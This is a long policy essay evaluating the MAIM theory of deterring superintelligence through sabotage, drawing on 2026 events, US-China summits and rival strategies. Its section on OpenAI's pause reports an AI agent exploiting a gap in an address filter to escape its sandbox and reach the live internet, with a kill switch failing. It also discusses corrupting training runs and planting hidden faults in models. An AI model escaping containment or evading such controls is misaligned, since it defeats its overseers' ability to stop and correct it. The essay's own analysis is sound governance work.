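The government's dispute with Anthropic involved real compulsion, but over how the military could use the company's models, not how fast it built them. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of defence work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation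 Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case shows that Washington can hurt an AI company by refusing to buy its products or let contractors use them, but this doesn't mean it can stop the company. Anthropic remained free to train models for its other customers, and news that it hoped for a $2 trillion valuation emerged three days after the appeals court ruled. The government had also punished a company that wanted limits on the use of its AI, which is an odd lesson for other companies about restraint. Anthropic warned investors that its views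 on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

A US president might not have the legal authority to order a company to halt its research. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike, but less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had needed authority from Congress. Broad emergency laws now exist, but the Defense Production Act is designed mainly to get companies to produce more, and the main law on economic emergencies covers dealings with a foreign connection. Government lawyers might interpret one of these laws broadly enough to cover a domestic training run. The company could challenge that interpretation in court, and an intelligence recursion might be over before the courts ruled.

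### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can stop its most advanced work quickly if it wants to. It announced its first pause in August, after deciding that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy then required it to stop development, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The second pause followed an accident on 20 September. An AI agent was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training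 after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed during the incident. The pause ended on 1 October.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes a new central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This removes one practical objection to MAIM, that a company might be unable to comply with a demand to stop. The system could also give saboteurs a new target. Someone who took control of it might interrupt the company's work, though probably only briefly, without damaging any chips.

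Pruet and colleagues propose that governments measure how long it would take to bring a country's computing power into national service. Deterrence depends more on how long it would take to shut down a project's chips after a government decides to stop it. OpenAI has reduced the technical part of that delay to seconds, but the legal part could take months. OpenAI also chose to begin both of its pauses because of its own safety concerns, so neither shows that it would stop because a foreign government objected, or because Washington passed the objection on.

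### Why a government might let its companies race

A state that wants an atomic bomb has to decide to build one, find the money and recruit the scientists. But private companies have already started developing AI, so a government that does nothing has in effect chosen to race, and it faces a difficult decision only if it wants to hold back.

MIRI suggests that governments may let AI companies continue because they fear that any intervention would hurt their chance of winning. Officials who don't fully understand how the companies work may worry about disrupting them. Officials would also be blamed if they ordered a halt and China won, but they could share the blame with the companies and any attacker if they didn't intervene and sabotage or an accident followed.

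Governments would also struggle to replace what the companies do. Pruet and colleagues estimate that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The largest American cloud companies were spending several hundred billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025, when the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion. Officials who count on this private investment for military advantage have a strong reason not to interrupt it. Pruet and colleagues work for an AI company, so they have an interest in showing how much governments need the industry, but the spending gap is large enough that their point probably holds.

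Hendrycks and colleagues propose fairly light regulation at home, though they reject a hands-off policy, which would excuse companies even from testing whether their models could help make weapons. They want sales of advanced chips to require licences, with exemptions for buyers who have a good record. They also want incentives for companies to prevent misuse, and they want AI agents to follow the spirit of existing law. If companies automate AI research, they recommend extensive monitoring. But they rely mainly on the threat of foreign sabotage to prevent an intelligence recursion.

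Light regulation lets companies keep producing useful AI and avoids the alarm that a state-run project would cause abroad. But it might leave a president who received a clear threat, believed it and wanted to comply with no lawful way to do so in time. At a minimum, the government would need companies to report when AI was taking over their research, and it would need clear authority to stop them at once. Neither requires a large bureaucracy, so supporters of MAIM could accept both and still prefer light regulation.

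Supporters of deterrence might reply that governments would quickly acquire the powers to restrain AI companies once the danger was obvious. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But because that law followed an attack, it doesn't show that governments would act early enough for deterrence to prevent one.

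### China's hold over its companies

Beijing would find it easier to comply with a threat because Chinese law gives it power over private companies. Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that Chinese companies must assist their government at any time. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work, and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public.

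China has also shown how abruptly it can stop a private company's plans. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology firm that had expected to raise more than $34 billion. They acted two days before its shares were due to start trading, without months of court proceedings over whether they had the authority.

A government that can stop a company may not know what the company is doing. Managers may exaggerate their progress to win subsidies or hide it to avoid attention, and local officials who want a successful AI industry may help them. China's leaders, like America's, could also let a company continue because they want to win.

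The difference between the two systems could lead to dangerous misunderstandings. Washington might truthfully tell Beijing that it had no legal power to stop an American company. Chinese leaders, who are used to companies obeying them, might take this as an excuse and treat the project as the American government's own. American officials could make a similar mistake by assuming that Beijing had approved everything a Chinese company did.

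It also means a threat is likely to restrain China more than the United States. China's smaller project is already easier to deter, because less reliable sabotage is enough to make it not worth pursuing. If Beijing can also order its companies to stop and Washington can't, MAIM will work best against the country that is behind.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a company has openly released a model's weights, a state can't destroy every copy through sabotage. It could still disable large data centres where someone might run thousands of copies at once. That could hinder a recursion, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist who needed only one copy. The state could also delay the next version.

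The best time to sabotage a model is before its developer releases it. Hackers could corrupt the training so that the finished model performs badly, and the developer might then not bother to publish it. Planting a hidden fault in a model that users will download would be much more reckless, because the attacker's own companies and allies might download it too.

Open release also changes the reason for sabotage. A government that fears domination may welcome a rival's company publishing its best model, because no state then has a monopoly on it. But another developer with enough chips might use the model to start its own recursive self-improvement. The government would then have to watch every large cluster of chips rather than one company's laboratory.

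Hendrycks and colleagues leave the problem of privately held copies of an AI mostly to nonproliferation. The home government would have to enforce it, because a foreign rival can't sabotage thousands of copies. The threat of sabotage could at most give that government another reason to prevent the AI's release.

### Would governments take over the laboratories?

A company can't defend its data centres against a hostile state without its government's help. If it asks, the government may offer intelligence warnings, security checks on staff and perhaps air defences. In return, the government could demand more access to the company's models and more influence over what the company builds. The threat of sabotage could therefore lead to the state-run project that MAIM's supporters most want to avoid.

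Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the American government owned nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, but hired private companies to run many of the plants. A government that came to see AI as a comparable danger might make a similar arrangement with AI companies.

The Anthropic case may show milder pressure in the same direction. If a company's ability to influence its own models is a security risk, as the appeals court's majority accepted, the Pentagon has a reason to want control of the models it relies on. But military control of one product is much less than ownership of a laboratory, and the administration's accord mostly leaves the companies to govern themselves.

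A government takeover of the AI project would fix some of the weaknesses in deterrence. The government would know much more about the project, could stop it without going to court, and would itself bear more of the losses from sabotage. It could also take responsibility for the project in talks with a rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state-run project to build superintelligence to cause "extreme escalation", because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance. Such a project would be easier to identify than a dozen competing companies, and easier to justify attacking, since a military laboratory is a clearer legal target than a civilian data centre. The government might also find it harder to give up the project after investing public money and its reputation in it.

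A partial government takeover might be the hardest to interpret. If American soldiers guarded a company's data centre and officials joined its meetings, Washington might be trying to keep the company below a red line, but Beijing could see it as the start of a new Manhattan Project.

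## Have governments acted as the theory predicts?

In the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that states are "already approaching" such a standoff, or that one "could emerge". Only the first statement describes a standoff that already exists, and Hendrycks backed away from it when he told Lawfare he wasn't claiming China already thought in these terms.

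The first version predicts that governments are spying on rival AI projects to learn how close they are to the danger point, and preparing ways to disable them. It also predicts that governments are warning each other, because the paper's argument depends on each side's readiness to attack being common knowledge. Finally, it predicts that the leading country is holding back from a bid for dominance because it expects sabotage.

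Governments spy, prepare cyberattacks and hold back for many reasons, but this behaviour supports MAIM only if they do it because they fear what a rival's AI project might become.

### Spying on AI companies

There is good evidence that foreign spies and companies want American AI technology. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while setting up a business in China.

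In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and uses them to train a different model. Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the aim is also to understand how the original model reasons.

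The Ding case and the distillation campaign were spying for advantage. Chip designs and model outputs help a competitor catch up, but they reveal little about whether an American company is about to let AI take over its research. A government trying to enforce a limit would want to know what the company plans to do next, how much of that research its staff still supervise, and where its power and cooling are most vulnerable to sabotage.

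A hidden microphone could pick up some of that. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room where staff discussed confidential technical and strategic matters. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to plant more devices around the building (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). He is presumed innocent, and Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that prosecutors had not alleged a motive or accused any foreign government of directing him. The attorney general described the case as an attempted theft of intellectual property, which would again be spying for advantage.

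Another case is harder to classify because the stolen information could serve two purposes. The security company Proofpoint says a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). Those experts' emails might show whether Washington was planning a bid for superintelligence, but they might also show which chips it was going to ban next. The best evidence of a spy's purpose is therefore what the government does with the information. A government that uses it to build a better model was after an advantage, while one that warns its rival to stop a particular project is trying to enforce a limit.

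MAIM's supporters could answer that theft itself restrains the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts stealing a model's weights on the same rung of its escalation ladder as covertly spoiling a training run. But if every theft that narrows a rival's lead counts as MAIM, ordinary industrial espionage confirms the theory, and it is hard to imagine evidence against it.

Less is publicly known about American spying on Chinese projects. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration did ask intelligence agencies to prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. The plan's full title begins *Winning the Race*, which suggests that the administration was thinking mainly about staying ahead.

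### Prepared attacks and official doctrine

China has prepared attacks that could shut down American data centres, though apparently not because of AI. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials indirectly admitted the campaign at a meeting in Geneva that December, and that the Americans present thought the officials were linking it to US support for Taiwan.

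Hackers who can cut off a city's electricity may also be able to cut off a data centre's, so China may already have part of the capability that MAIM requires. But the hacking campaign began years before *Superintelligence Strategy* was published, and China would have had the same reason to prepare for a war over Taiwan even without large language models.

In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a cyber strategy called "defend forward", which allows American forces to disrupt hostile hackers at their source, before they attack. The strategy is aimed at hackers, not at laboratories training AI models, although disrupting either takes much the same skills.

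Hendrycks and Khoja point out that such preparations are part of these agencies' ordinary work. Finding them is therefore only weak evidence that governments fear superintelligence.

Official statements about AI support some of MAIM's premises but not its conclusion. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. That is close to the fear that is supposed to lead to sabotage, but his proposed remedy was for Russia to share the technology if it took the lead. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists the circumstances in which the country might use nuclear weapons, and a rival's AI project is not among them.

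China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and coercive measures. This is a complaint about American chip controls, but having made it, China would find it awkward to announce that it might sabotage other countries' AI projects.

American policy on protecting data centres goes against what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for MAIM. They want governments to promise not to fortify large AI projects, whereas the AI Action Plan calls for high-security data centres, for military and intelligence use, that can withstand the most capable state attackers. The two are compatible if the secure sites only run finished models, but a foreign government might not be able to tell whether that is the case.

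### Chip controls as a slower kind of denial

The United States openly holds back Chinese AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. This is a form of denial, but it works slowly and doesn't involve sabotage. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was still the H200, which is in the company's second tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

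MAIM's deterrent threat is conditional, but export controls on chips apply whether or not a Chinese company is attempting an intelligence recursion. China can't have them lifted by promising not to attempt one, so they deny it chips without giving it a reason for restraint. The controls also have a different purpose from MAIM, which is supposed to stop any country, including the United States, from getting too far ahead. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

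The controls may also make it harder to deny China chips later. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese commentators think more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, Washington will lose one of its few ways to slow a Chinese project without attacking it.

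### What the 2026 summits put in writing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became a regular subject of their talks. After the first meeting, in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) published an analysis that welcomed the idea of a "relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But in July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

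At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed in writing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American text is not specifically about superintelligence in Hendrycks's sense.

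Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two countries' militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

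The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced much less in writing. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum" instead of "joint", and there was little text to check the wording against. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

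Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He first said this applied to "any" military decision made by AI, then only to "major" military actions. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment.

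Even a detailed version of Bessent's agreement would not restrain the projects MAIM is meant to deter. It covers how armed forces use AI, not how companies build it, so a country could begin an intelligence recursion without breaking the agreement. A rival could also sabotage the data centre used for the recursion without breaking the agreement, as long as a person gave the order.

The September commitments are closer to what MAIM's supporters want. A government whose training run failed for unknown reasons could use the incident channel to ask whether the other side was responsible, and the military memorandum could help keep a cyberattack from looking like the start of a war. But none of the eight items on Xinhua's list mentions a limit on AI development or a penalty for exceeding one. The two governments have begun to adopt some of MAIM's safety measures without the deterrence that the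 theory expected would persuade them to do so.

### Has the leader held back?

The United States has shown little sign of slowing AI development for fear of China. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. American companies were still building the world's largest data centres, and Anthropic's AI was leading a rapidly growing share of the company's research. OpenAI paused its most advanced work twice, but for its own safety reasons.

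Supporters of MAIM could reply that the threat is meant to prevent only fully automated research, which Anthropic had not achieved in August. But companies might have fallen short of that simply because their models weren't good enough.

The absence of recursion so far is only weak evidence that fear of sabotage is restraining the AI powers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this fear is already restraining them. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no recursion by December 2026 is 99 per cent if it is, and still 95 per cent if it isn't, because the technology isn't ready. Seeing no recursion by then should raise the observer's estimate only to about 31 per cent.

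Restraint would be much better evidence once companies were clearly able to start a recursion. If there were then only a 20 per cent chance that they would all hold back without fear of sabotage, seeing them all hold back would raise the estimate from 30 to about 68 per cent. The observer would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new law or a frightening accident.

### Why the threats might be missing

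One explanation is that neither government expected a sudden, decisive lead, as Mazarr judged in early 2026. In his account, Chinese experts considered the spread and use of AI as important as having the best model. They also thought that open models could win China global influence even if they were less powerful. Consistent with this account, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai that July. A government that expected the first superintelligence to bring a decisive lead would have less reason to care who was using its current models.

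At least four other explanations are possible. The AI powers may already be deterred and see no need to discuss it. They may be sabotaging each other in secret. They may be waiting because the danger point hasn't come. Or would-be saboteurs may themselves be deterred, because attacking a nuclear power seems worse than letting it get ahead. Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
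|---|---|---|
| Leaders expect gradual progress | Internal assessments that treat AI as a long economic and military competition | Secret planning for a sudden defeat |
| The leader is already deterred | Records of a government slowing a project because it feared an attack | A recursion that goes ahead despite a clear warning |
| Sabotage is secret | Leaks or forensic traces that link failed training runs to a foreign agency | Thorough investigations that find only ordinary faults |
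| The danger point hasn't come | Threats that begin as research becomes fully automated | Months of known automated research with no foreign reaction |
| Saboteurs are deterred | Attack plans that leaders considered and rejected as too dangerous | An attack on a nuclear rival's project |

Most of this evidence is secret and may stay so for a long time. Historians reconstructed the Kennedy administration's plans against China's bomb from documents that became public decades later. A similar plan against an AI project could exist today without outsiders knowing.

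Even proof of secret sabotage would only partly support MAIM, because sabotage can't deter a country that doesn't notice it. Two countries secretly sabotaging each other's training runs would be in a covert conflict, not the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The fourth explanation is the easiest to test with public evidence, because companies have begun to announce how close they are to automating AI research. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Trump and Xi met about two weeks later, and the only specific agreement on AI that was reported was about military decisions. This is weak evidence against MAIM, since Anthropic's threshold is well short of full automation. If a company announces that AI has taken over its research completely and rival governments still do nothing, that will be much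 stronger evidence against the theory.

### The reply that norms will change

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a serious provocation, but they expect this to change as the stakes become clear. They add that many American analysts already understand the argument, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert.

However, political leaders decide whether to threaten a nuclear power, and they may disagree with analysts. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more measured, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Leaders can change their minds quickly after a shock, so their current views don't prove that the norms will stay as they are. But if governments will accept sabotage only after their views have changed, MAIM is a forecast of how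 they will think rather than a description of how they think now.

The forecast would also be easier to test if its supporters said what early signs to expect. Growing alarm about AI wouldn't be enough to support the forecast, because two frightened governments might agree to limit AI instead of threatening each other.

The new incident channel could provide an early sign of whether the two governments will act as the theory predicts. If they define an "AI incident" as an accident or a cyberattack, the channel will help only after something has gone wrong. If they also agree to tell each other before letting AI take over research, each will have accepted that the other has a legitimate interest in what its laboratories do. That would make threats to stop such research easier to justify.

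## What do critics propose instead?

MAIM's critics have proposed at least four alternatives. In two of them, from researchers at RAND, countries protect their AI projects and try to get through the arrival of superintelligence without attacking one another. MIRI would keep the threats but move the red line earlier, to the production or concentration of chips. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a harsher option, in which the United States fortifies and hides its projects and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them.

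The table compares these proposals on three of MAIM's main problems: the temptation to strike first, how much each side must be able to see, and loss of control.

| Proposal | Temptation to strike first | What each side must see | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient Equilibrium | Lower if AI advances gradually | A rival's overall progress, and who carried out an attack | Helps people cope with accidents, but doesn't slow development |
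| AGI Rideout | Lower, because attacks achieve less | New military uses of AI | Little direct effect |
| Earlier red lines | Low once limits are in place, but high while states are imposing them | Chip factories and large data centres | Much less likely while the limits hold |
| Fortify and retaliate | High until the defences are finished | Little beyond the threat itself | Left to the builder |

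### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to achieve much by themselves, but thinks the promises would give both sides something to build on. The governments could then work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also show by its conduct that it won't use new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries.

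Mazarr also wants better intelligence about AI in China and elsewhere, including early signs of accidents and misuse. He wants continued investment in both the everyday use of AI and better models, because a country that never falls far behind has less reason to do something desperate.

He emphasizes resilience most. AI companies would hide, disperse, duplicate and defend their facilities so that no single attack could cripple the industry. The rest of society would prepare for attacks and accidents with stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans, and ways to keep working when some systems fail. The country would also keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

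An attack that achieves little and brings retaliation is less tempting than one that might end the contest. Resilient Equilibrium also makes mistakes less damaging. Under MAIM, a government that overestimates its rival's progress may attack a data centre, whereas under Mazarr's plan it would probably just spend too much on research or defence. It also wouldn't have to identify exactly when a project became dangerous. But each government would need good intelligence about the other's projects while hiding its own, and the better each hid its projects, the less the other would know.

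The plan offers less protection against loss of control. A hospital that can work without its network might keep running through a cyberattack by a rogue AI agent, but backup systems would be little use against a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Mazarr counts work on alignment and control as part of resilience, but he sets no limit on how fast either country may develop AI. Two governments determined to keep up with each other would each be tempted to neglect that work.

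### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI whatever course the technology takes. They don't offer a way to win the race or slow it down. Their approach resembles an idea from nuclear planning, that a country whose forces can survive an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning.

They are responding to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review of their strategy, summarises the assumptions behind an all-out race: America gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each assumption independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 per cent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

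According to the review, the strategy includes hardening, dispersing and duplicating AI facilities and protecting the people who work on them. It would also create a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for destabilising military uses, and a Strategic AI Response Agency as part of an effort to develop countermeasures faster.

Karl Mueller explained in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues that defences discourage an attack only if it costs the attacker something. Hackers who can keep trying for almost nothing have little reason to stop, even if most attempts fail. The owner pays for the defences in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The review therefore questions whether Rideout would be as cheap as its proponents suggest.

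It also points out an apparent contradiction in Frelinger and Mueller's argument. They criticise MAIM for assuming a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet they expect an intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. This objection to their proposal is fair for cyberweapons, which can stay hidden until someone uses them. It is weaker for missiles and drones, because testing, manufacturing and deploying them gives spies and satellites more to find.

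Rideout would help prevent loss of control mainly indirectly. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that the major powers must remain reasonably stable for people to build a way of living with AI that leaves them meaningful control. A July 2026 RAND analysis adds a selfish reason for caution, because a country that manages AI accidents well could do better than the country that wins the race. But that advantage matters only if the accidents are survivable, and Rideout would let companies approach superintelligence as fast as they liked.

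### Red lines at the chips

MIRI suggests drawing the red line at manufacturing advanced chips, or at concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Deterrence would then prevent countries from developing the most advanced AI at all, instead of stopping them at the last moment.

Chip factories and large data centres are much easier to see than a change in how a company uses its AI. Drawing the line early also leaves more time to respond, because a rival without a large data centre would first have to build one. If sabotage delayed construction by six months, the rival would still be far from superintelligence when work resumed.

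The same chips also do ordinary work, so a strict limit on them would affect businesses and scientists who had no interest in superintelligence. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's other benefits. A government would also have to threaten force over a factory that had broken no law. Many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a threat to chip production there could start a war over Taiwan's political status, which was disputed long before AI became a concern.

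The limit would also have been easier to set in April 2025, when MIRI proposed it, because the largest AI sites have grown much bigger since then. States could still forbid larger sites, but if the existing ones were already too dangerous, states would have to force the owners to shut them down, which is harder than deterring someone from building them. The limit would probably also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

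While such limits held, they would do more than either RAND strategy to prevent loss of control, because nobody would have the computing power to build a superintelligence. They would also remove the main reason for a first strike. The danger would come at the start, when a government told to give up its lead might decide to use it instead.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a more permissive plan through a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They publish all AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating all existing ones, and putting them in data centres that both sides can audit. AI development continues, so people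 give up fewer of its benefits than under MIRI's proposal, but the governments have to cooperate much more closely.

### Fortify, conceal and retaliate

Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite option, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. It would also harden those projects and make it difficult for an enemy to judge their progress or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky and don't recommend it, but they note that it keeps a decisive American victory possible. They also think it isn't obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

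A threat this large is hard to believe, but Mueller lists ways to make it more convincing. Leaders can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, or put the sites near towns so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, want data centres far from towns to make escalation less likely. Even with Mueller's measures, massive retaliation would do little to deter an attacker who expected to remain anonymous.

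Adam Khoja, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilising. Physical defences would be most provocative before they worked, because a rival that saw them being built would have only until they were finished to attack.

Concealment would also hide things the United States wanted its rival to know. Fortifications can't deter a government that hasn't heard of them, and that government may think a hidden project is more advanced than it is.

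This option doesn't directly address loss of control, and it takes away other countries' chance to stop a project that its builder can't control. A leader that felt safe from sabotage might spend more time on safety tests. But if its rival fortified too, the leader would still have to worry about losing the race.

### Should AI projects be vulnerable or protected?

The RAND researchers want AI projects protected so that no country gains by attacking them, whereas MAIM's supporters want projects to stay vulnerable so that no country can win alone. Mueller writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He also doubts that the United States could easily make its projects vulnerable enough to reassure China, because they are large, partly duplicated, and mostly controlled by private companies.

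Which policy is safer depends largely on whether a decisive lead could come suddenly. If it couldn't, a well-protected data centre would be much like a well-protected factory. Its owner might get richer and stronger, but the rival would have years to respond, and an attack would risk a damaging failure just to delay a modest loss. Mueller would be right that most protective measures do little to threaten other states.

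If a few months of automated research could put one country far ahead, the same defenses would protect that country while it built the means to disarm everyone else. Its rival would have to attack before the defenses were finished or risk being disarmed. This is the "opaque, heavily hardened race" that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. Frelinger and Mueller could answer that they are not proposing a race, but the anonymous review points out that Beijing might see the same preparations as a bid for a technological monopoly.

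Fearon gives the best reasons to expect that AI will not bring sudden military dominance. A state that learned its submarines were becoming easier to find could move some of them to inland waters that enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't reach, such as Lake Superior for the United States or Lake Baikal for Russia. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance. These ideas are alarming, but they show how hard it would be to leave a nuclear power with no way to retaliate. Fearon also expects a delay between an AI inventing a weapon and anyone using it, because people or robots would still have to build the weapon and learn to operate it. He concludes that the United States has less reason to adopt costly or extreme policies out of fear that China will reach AGI first.

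OpenAI's paper on AI and international security gives a hypothetical example on the other side. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, the next ten years would bring a century of ordinary progress. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life. Hiding in a lake would keep enemy ships away but might not defeat the new sensors.

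A fast enough recursion would also undermine Rideout's plan to counter new weapons as they appear. If a countermeasure takes six months to field and the rival's weapons research runs at twice its normal speed, the rival makes a year's progress in that time. At ten times the normal speed, it makes five years' progress, and the countermeasure may be useless when it arrives. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was roughly a doubling of the speed of AI research, but weapons research may not accelerate as much. On that evidence, the RAND strategies look workable for now, but they would become much less so if AI took over the research completely. Mazarr partly accepts this when he says that a single profound threshold could change his assessment.

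Governments have to choose before they know which view is right, because dispersing an industry takes years and nobody can quickly make a buried data centre vulnerable again. Some precautions make sense under either view. Protecting hospitals and water supplies doesn't shield a superintelligence project from attack, so MAIM's supporters have little reason to object. Mueller thinks better ways to identify attackers would be desirable under any of the strategies. The choice is hard only for the few sites capable of running a recursion. Even there, a government would struggle to protect the power grid for everyone else while leaving the data centre's supply open to attack.

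### Who would enforce a promise?

Hendrycks and Khoja object that voluntary halts need enforcement. This objection applies less directly to Mazarr's pledge, which forbids attacks rather than research. A missile strike would be an obvious violation, but a covert cyberattack might not be. A government would also be most tempted to break its promise when it thought its rival was about to win.

In late 2026, Martin and Kelly responded to this problem in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, a pledge needs much less enforcement, because neither government expects to gain by breaking it. Root's game, however, leads to mutual sabotage when played only once. Results like these depend on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning alone, so the argument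 again depends on whether a decisive lead is possible.

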